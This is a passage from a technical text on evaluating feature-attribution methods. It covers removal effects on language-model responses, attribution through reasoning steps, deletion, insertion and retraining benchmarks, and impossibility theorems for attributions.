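Removing source A divides the probability of the original response by three, an effect of 1.1. But 60% of the model's responses still give 30 days, in different words. Removing source B has an effect of only 0.12, yet "No" becomes the most probable response. A's fixed-response score is far higher than B's, although only removing B changes the answer the customer is likely to get.

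The alternative is to generate new responses after each removal and compare their content. This takes much more computation, because the model has to generate each response token by token and a single sample is mostly noise. With 100 samples, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. At that sample size, testing 200 sentences takes 20,100 responses, including 100 for the full input, instead of 201 passes. Somebody also has to decide which responses count as the same, which is trivial for a multiple-choice letter but not for a paragraph of advice.

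Shilpika and colleagues compute attributions for a fixed response. Where they sampled responses, they ran each prompt 500 times and fixed the most frequent one. In a separate experiment, they replaced each token with its most plausible substitutes, which together covered 90% of the probability, and let the model generate new responses. Replacing tokens with attributions far from zero led to more varied responses and reproduced the original response less often.

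This agreement results partly from the method. A token with an attribution near zero is usually easy to guess, so it has few plausible substitutes, and the original token is often one of them. The experiment also counted two responses as different even if only one token differed.

The two approaches can also give different results, as they did for the word "Passage" in the Cassini prompt. The negative attribution of the word's second half applied only to the original response, and the better answer appeared only when the researchers let the model generate a new response. A change to the prompt can make the original response more probable but still leave it less probable than another response.

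### Evidence that passes through the reasoning

Many current models write intermediate steps before they answer. This makes the choice between fixed and new responses more important, because the steps repeat evidence from the prompt. Once the model has written "the limit is 30 days, and the customer bought it last week", deleting the policy sentence from the prompt may leave the final "yes" just as probable. The leave-one-out effect on the answer is then close to zero, even though the model used that sentence to reach it.

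Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, found a similar problem in models that reason about pictures. In one picture, the important clue was a police officer's cap. A method that counted only direct contributions to the answer ranked the cap 164th out of 176 image patches, because the cap had influenced the answer indirectly, through words in the reasoning such as "wearing" and "badge". Following the strongest single route back from the answer raised the cap to 51st place, and adding up all the routes raised it to second.

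VTRACE takes the strength of each link between tokens from the model's attention, and uses perturbation to decide how much weight to give the image relative to the text. It replaces all the image tokens with padding, then all the text tokens, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the fixed response falls each time. If the falls are 2, 5 and 6, the Shapley value of the image is ½ × (2 + 6 − 5) = 1.5 and that of the text is 4.5, so the image patches get a quarter of the total attribution.

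This split raises the same doubts as mask tokens, since a prompt made entirely of padding is unlike a model's normal input. It partly avoids the copying problem because Yuan and colleagues mainly score the whole response, including the reasoning. Removing the image makes the word "badge" itself less probable, and that drop counts towards the image's measured importance even if the final answer no longer depends on the image.

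In tests that removed and restored tokens in ranked order, VTRACE improved on seven other methods by an average of 7.1% for restoring and 18.0% for removing. These figures are for images and text ranked together, and they slightly overstate VTRACE's advantage because the test scores the same fixed response that VTRACE used to set the balance between the two. Ranking only image patches gives a cleaner comparison, because the balance can't affect their order. On MMStar, one of the six datasets, VTRACE scored 0.600 for restoring patches, compared with 0.563 for the runner-up (higher is better).

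In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues test which steps of a model's reasoning matter by having the model reason again. They stop the model just before a sentence, let it continue 100 times, and compare the final answers with those it reaches when the original sentence is in place. They count only the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, since a model often writes the same step in other words.

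Suppose the model reaches the right answer in 90% of the continuations that keep the sentence and in 40% of those that begin with a different step. The sentence raised the chance of the right answer by 50 percentage points, however often the later reasoning repeats its content. The continuations generated after one sentence are reused as the comparison for the next, so a chain of 150 sentences takes about 15,000 continuations, or about 100 per sentence.

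The most influential sentences by this and two other measures were typically those in which the model made a plan or backtracked. A calculation that any sensible continuation would include tends to score low, even if the answer depends on it, because the model does it again a sentence later. Resampling works like conditional replacement in this respect, with the model itself supplying the plausible alternatives. If the model almost always writes the same step, few of the 100 continuations differ in meaning, which leaves little data on what would have happened without that step.

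## Testing whether a ranking is right

Two methods can rank the features of the same input differently, and there is usually no known correct ranking to check them against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore mostly test a ranking by removing the top-ranked features and measuring how quickly the output score falls.

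### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test works as follows.

1. Rank the features of one input by their attributions.
2. Run the model on the full input and record the output score, usually the probability of the predicted class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked feature, run the model again and record the new score.
4. Continue down the ranking, without restoring anything, until every feature is hidden.
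5. Average the recorded scores. A low average is good, because it means the score fell early.

An insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the features in the same order, so a high average is good. Petsiuk and colleagues, who used both tests for RISE, replaced pixels with black for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion. If both tests use the same replacement, insertion gives the same average as removing the features from least to most important, because the model runs on the same altered inputs.

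For the function 0.8 × max(x1, x2) + 0.2 × x3, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a replacement value of 0, occlusion gives x1, x2 and x3 attributions of 0, 0 and 0.2, while their Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Ranking | Order | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | x3, x1, x2 | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.65 | 0, 0.2, 1, 1 | 0.55 |
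| Shapley values | x1, x2, x3 | 1, 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.55 | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.65 |

Occlusion removes each feature alone and ranks first the one whose removal lowers the score most. If the deletion test uses the same features, replacement value and output score, its first step repeats that measurement, and no other ranking can lower the score more at that step. Occlusion's result on the first step is therefore no evidence that it is a good method.

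The guarantee doesn't extend beyond that point, and over the whole test occlusion does worse than Shapley values and even slightly worse than a random order, which averages 0.63. Ancona and colleagues' image of a zero showed the same pattern, with occlusion ahead only for about the first 20 pixels.

The replacement value can also distort a deletion test. If black patches make a classifier predict "crossword puzzle", the score for the original class drops sharply whatever the patches covered. This missingness bias can make a poor ranking look good.

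### Forty versions of the same test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the outcome depends on such choices. They ran 40 versions of the test on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five ways to fill the hidden patches, four patch counts (from 25 to 5,000) and two differently trained ResNet-50 classifiers. In each version they ranked a random order and five attribution methods, all based on gradients or similar backward passes.

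The methods ranked in 17 different orders when the most important patches were removed first, and in 23 when the least important were removed first. The table shows two of the fillings and three of the methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

| Filling | Patches removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training photograph | Most important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
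| Random training photograph | Least important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two rows and last in the other two. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone promoting a method could choose the version in which it does best.

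They trace much of the disagreement to how the classifier responds to random removal. Replacing patches with pieces of another photograph disrupts the classification, so the score for the original class falls quickly even when the patches are replaced in random order. The score falls much more slowly when a diffusion model generates plausible replacements.

Suppose random removal gives an average score of 0.2. Removing the most important patches first can lower this by at most 0.2, so good and bad methods score close together. Removing the least important first can raise it by up to 0.8, which leaves far more room to tell the methods apart. With a random average of 0.8, the reverse is true. The gaps between methods in the experiments followed this pattern. Their size had a correlation with the random average of 0.88 when the most important patches were removed first and −0.92 when the least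 important were removed first.

Blücher and colleagues therefore combine both orders in one measure, the symmetric relevance gain:

average score when the least important go first − average score when the most important go first.

A random order scores zero on average however the removed inputs are filled in, and the highest possible score is always 1. In the example with three inputs, Shapley values score 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10 and occlusion scores −0.10. Across the 40 versions, the combined measure produced only seven different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 with the combined measure, compared with more than 0.01 with either order alone.

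This makes it much harder to pick a flattering version of the test. It doesn't show that the seven rankings are right, since all 40 versions define importance by the effect of removing patches one after another.

Blücher and colleagues then compared more methods, using 25 patches and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels.

| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same filling as the test | 0.47 |
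| Shapley values, filled with the dataset mean | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Removing one patch at a time, same filling as the test | 0.33 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 |

They conclude that occlusion-based methods are significantly more faithful than methods that score single pixels. This holds for Shapley values even when their filling differs from the test's, so the 0.07 gained from a matching filling doesn't explain their whole lead over LRP. But removing one patch at a time, even with the test's filling, did slightly worse than LRP, which needs only a single backward pass. Ignoring the sign of gradient × input raised its score from 0.05 to 0.19, so much of its weakness came from the signs.

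### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of giving the model strange inputs. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), trains a new model on the altered images.

1. Use the original model to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour of the dataset.
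3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five models each time.

If a ranking is good, removing the top-ranked pixels should make accuracy fall quickly, because even a model retrained on images with blanked pixels can't recover the missing information. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed at random, a ResNet-50 trained only on whole images classified 0.5% of images correctly. One retrained on the blanked images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on clean images. Most of the drop in accuracy in an ordinary deletion test, which doesn't retrain the model, can therefore come from the blanks rather than the loss of information.

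In tests that retrained the model after removing pixels, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) all did worse than a random order, on three image collections and at every level of removal. They also did no better than a filter that marks edges and ignores the model. Averaging noisy gradients with SmoothGrad didn't help, but squaring them before averaging, or taking their variance, beat the random order by a wide margin. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

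They tested no occlusion methods, but two other papers did. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With the ranking from integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Extremal perturbations, the mask search by Fong and colleagues, did much better. So did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's internal activations. In *GANMEX* (2020), the best result came from occlusion that took its replacement values from a generated image of a rival class.

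Smoothness may account for part of this success. One of the methods introduced in the 2021 paper matched the leading methods once its map was smoothed. A smooth map gives neighbouring pixels similar ranks, so they tend to be removed together, which leaves a new model fewer nearby pixels from which to guess the missing ones. A smooth map can therefore score well without being more accurate about which pixels the original model used.

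### Which model does retraining test?

*GANMEX* raises a more basic objection, that retrained models tell us more about which features matter in the dataset than about which ones matter to the model under study. Suppose two columns are identical and the model uses only the first. The correct ranking puts the first column at the top and the second at the bottom. When the first column is removed and the model is retrained, the new model uses the second column and loses no accuracy, so the correct ranking appears useless.

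Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide an important feature. They argue that accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy is removed, and that measuring at several levels of removal should reveal this. In the example, however, accuracy drops only when the test removes the second column, which is last in the correct ranking because the model doesn't use it.

Their demonstration shows that a model can rely on features that carry no information about the answer. They generated rows of 16 features, only four of which were informative, and deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the other twelve were removed, but with retraining it held until the informative ones began to be removed. They take this as proof that retraining exposes a bad ranking.

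But all 16 features also contained the same random disturbance, in different amounts. A linear model can use the twelve to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four. Without the twelve, the original model loses accuracy because it relied on them for this correction, but a retrained model can learn to separate the signal from the disturbance using only the four. The ranking was wrong about which features contain the signal, but the original model did depend on the features ranked first.

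Retraining also takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, or 2,700 models in all. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes a faster test called ROAD (Remove and Debias), which keeps the original model and fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The filled images look less strange than images with blanks. The outline of the removed area is also harder to detect, which matters because a classifier can still identify a bird from a bird-shaped patch.

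With this filling, eight attribution methods ranked in almost the same order with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD tests the model that made the prediction, so the objection from *GANMEX* doesn't apply to it directly. However, agreement with retraining is good evidence for ROAD only if retraining is a good standard.

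### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a test case where they know which features the model must use. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reassigns the labels in an existing dataset so that the original content no longer predicts them well, and then adds a local mark, such as a watermark, that does predict them well.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each bird photograph gets the label "finch" or "sparrow", and every "finch" gets a watermark in one corner. No model can be right more than half the time, on average, without using that corner. A model with 95% accuracy must use it, so an attribution method that highlights the bird instead is wrong.

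Occlusion can still be wrong when a model's "sparrow" label depends on the absence of a watermark in one corner of the image. Covering the empty corner with a similar colour doesn't change the model's output, so occlusion gives the corner no importance. Only a replacement that adds the watermark would show that the corner matters.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses 50,000 training and 500 test images of computer-drawn birds from 50 invented species. Each complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the researchers can remove any part without leaving a black patch. Removing a part never turns one species into another. Named parts are also closer than single pixels to how people describe a bird. But if a part's importance is defined as how far the score falls when that part alone is removed, occluding one part at a time is correct by definition, just as it scores best on the first step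 of a deletion test.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) tests methods on pairs of models and pairs of inputs for which a feature should matter more in one case than in the other. For example, a dog in a kitchen should matter more to a model that classifies objects than to one that classifies rooms. Some widely used methods were more likely than others to assign high importance to features that mattered little.

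Removal has a mixed record in tests with a known answer. It gave the right answer for Mozer and Smolensky's small network, but Shapley values computed with replacements from other rows often failed on Frye and colleagues' artificial outliers.

A method that does well in a test of this kind may not do as well on ordinary models, because a watermark that alone determines the output is easier to find than a faint texture that combines with twenty others. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic test environment so that the right answer is certain, and acknowledges that this may look primitive next to real data and the networks trained on it. The environment is meant for examining methods under controlled conditions before anyone deploys them, so a method's failure there is more informative than its success.

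### Benchmarks from 2026

Two recent benchmarks show that scoring a method remains difficult. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test for language models that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise sets the word's internal numbers to zero. The test then measures how much the probabilities for the next token change.

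If a method gives higher attributions overall, the test keeps more of the text, and the method can score better for that reason alone. For two words with attributions of 0.8 and 0.2, the test keeps one word on average. Squaring the attributions gives 0.64 and 0.04, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but the test then keeps only 0.68 of a word on average. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's attributions to a power chosen so that the test keeps the same share of words for every method. They then repeat the test for many shares.

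They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two older open models, and compared attention weights, several gradient methods and one method that removes tokens inside the network. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, did well when the test removed the important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. As with ContextCite, the same researchers proposed both the method and the measure, so the mixed result is perhaps more convincing than the favorable one. Zeroing a word's internal numbers is also a questionable way to remove it, as Hase and colleagues' comparison showed.

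In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, on eight image models. They found that rankings of methods from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to vision transformers. However, seven of the eight models were transformer variants, so a single network represented all convolutional networks.

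One of their measures, faithfulness correlation, barely distinguished between the methods. Like the check for Sensitivity-n, it hides random sets of features and compares the fall in the score with the sum of the hidden features' attributions. The result may be weak because large random sets of pixels all contain a similar mix of important and unimportant ones, so the sums hardly differ and noise in the model's response dominates the correlation.

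Another measure checked whether a map pointed to the main object. Grad-CAM and a close relative did best on most models when any point inside a box around the object counted as correct. A stricter comparison with the object's exact outline showed that much of their lead came from the box test being too easy. Neither version tests whether the model used the object, because if a model relies on the background, a correct map should point there.

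### A method trained on the test

If everyone judges attributions by deletion and insertion, it makes sense to produce attributions that do well on those tests. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network, Ra-NEM, to do this. It takes the classifier's internal numbers for a photograph and gives every pixel a score. In training, the procedure picks k at random, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the others with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts Ra-NEM, but not the classifier, so that the classifier assigns a higher probability to its original class.

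The table gives the average insertion score minus the average deletion score for four image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs that Ra-NEM had not trained on.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 12.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.092 |
| Saliency | 0.294 | 0.008 |

Because the photographs were new, the result shows that Ra-NEM learned something general about which pixels preserve a classifier's prediction. It also finds those pixels thousands of times faster than RISE. It is close to the right tool for someone who wants to send only a tenth of an image's pixels over a slow connection and still have the classifier recognise the image.

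The score is much weaker evidence of whether Ra-NEM explains the classifier better than RISE does, because only Ra-NEM was trained on the measure used to compare them. A network trained to raise the score could learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, as Fong and Vedaldi's unrestricted masks did.

Møller and colleagues reply that they trained Ra-NEM with three kinds of replacement and a random number of pixels, so it could not adapt to one version of the test. They also tested it on one classifier with each replacement separately, and it still scored better than RISE and integrated gradients. But these replacements (noise, black and blur) were the same three used in training. A replacement that Ra-NEM was not trained on, such as one generated by a diffusion model, would be a stronger test.

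Other checks give more independent support. Ra-NEM's maps changed less than any other method's when the photographs changed slightly. They also changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, so Ra-NEM doesn't simply outline the main object regardless of the classifier. Ra-NEM changed ResNet-50's prediction by removing only 17% of the pixels, compared with 24% for RISE, but it replaced them with black, which again matches its training.

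Ra-NEM did not rank first on every classifier. On VGG16 it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map from what it learned in training, whereas RISE runs the classifier on many altered versions of the photograph being explained.

### What an attribution cannot tell

All these tests check whether a ranking predicts the effect of removing features. People often want to know something else, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attributions can't be used to answer such questions reliably.

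The theorem covers methods with two properties.

- *Complete*: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- *Linear*: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley values, as SHAP computes them, and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the small range of values the user is asking about. The models considered must also be varied enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple bent lines outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

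Suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as rising or falling as income grows, and sees only the attributions. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the chance of saying "falling" when the model falls, and specificity is the chance of saying "rising" when it rises, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss achieves equality, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

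In each of three single-feature models, the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, so completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal f(2) − f(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a straight line | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B: rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C: falls until x = 1, then follows A | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

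A and B react in opposite ways despite having the same attribution, and C reacts the same way as A with a different attribution. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that raising a feature will raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. The attribution compares only the outputs at feature values 2 and 0, and the output can vary in any way between them.

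Occlusion isn't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But with a replacement value of 0, occlusion gives these three models the same attributions and is just as unhelpful for a question about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can be used to answer that question if the change is small enough.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem is about what a user can infer from them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests that it is unsurprising for a linear summary to fail on highly non-linear models. That criticism seems too harsh, since models B and C each have only one bend. The paper also proves another limit for very simple functions with one group of correlated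 features, and proposes scoring groups of features together as a remedy.

The guarantee fails in the worst case, but the methods might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on neural networks, using eight datasets of tables and images. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing on both questions. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing.

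The user can avoid this problem by running the model on the inputs in question. One run of each model at 2.1 gives 1.05 for A and 0.9 for B, which the user couldn't have determined from their attributions. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the user has only the attributions, while these runs show how the models behave in the range the user cares about. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, the bank can change her income to several higher values and compare the outputs. It still has to assume that nothing unusual happens between the values it tried.

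A different limit applies when a ranking has to cover more than one model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose two columns are identical, and two equally accurate models each use a different one. A faithful ranking puts a different column first for each model, so it can change when the bank retrains. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two columns tied.
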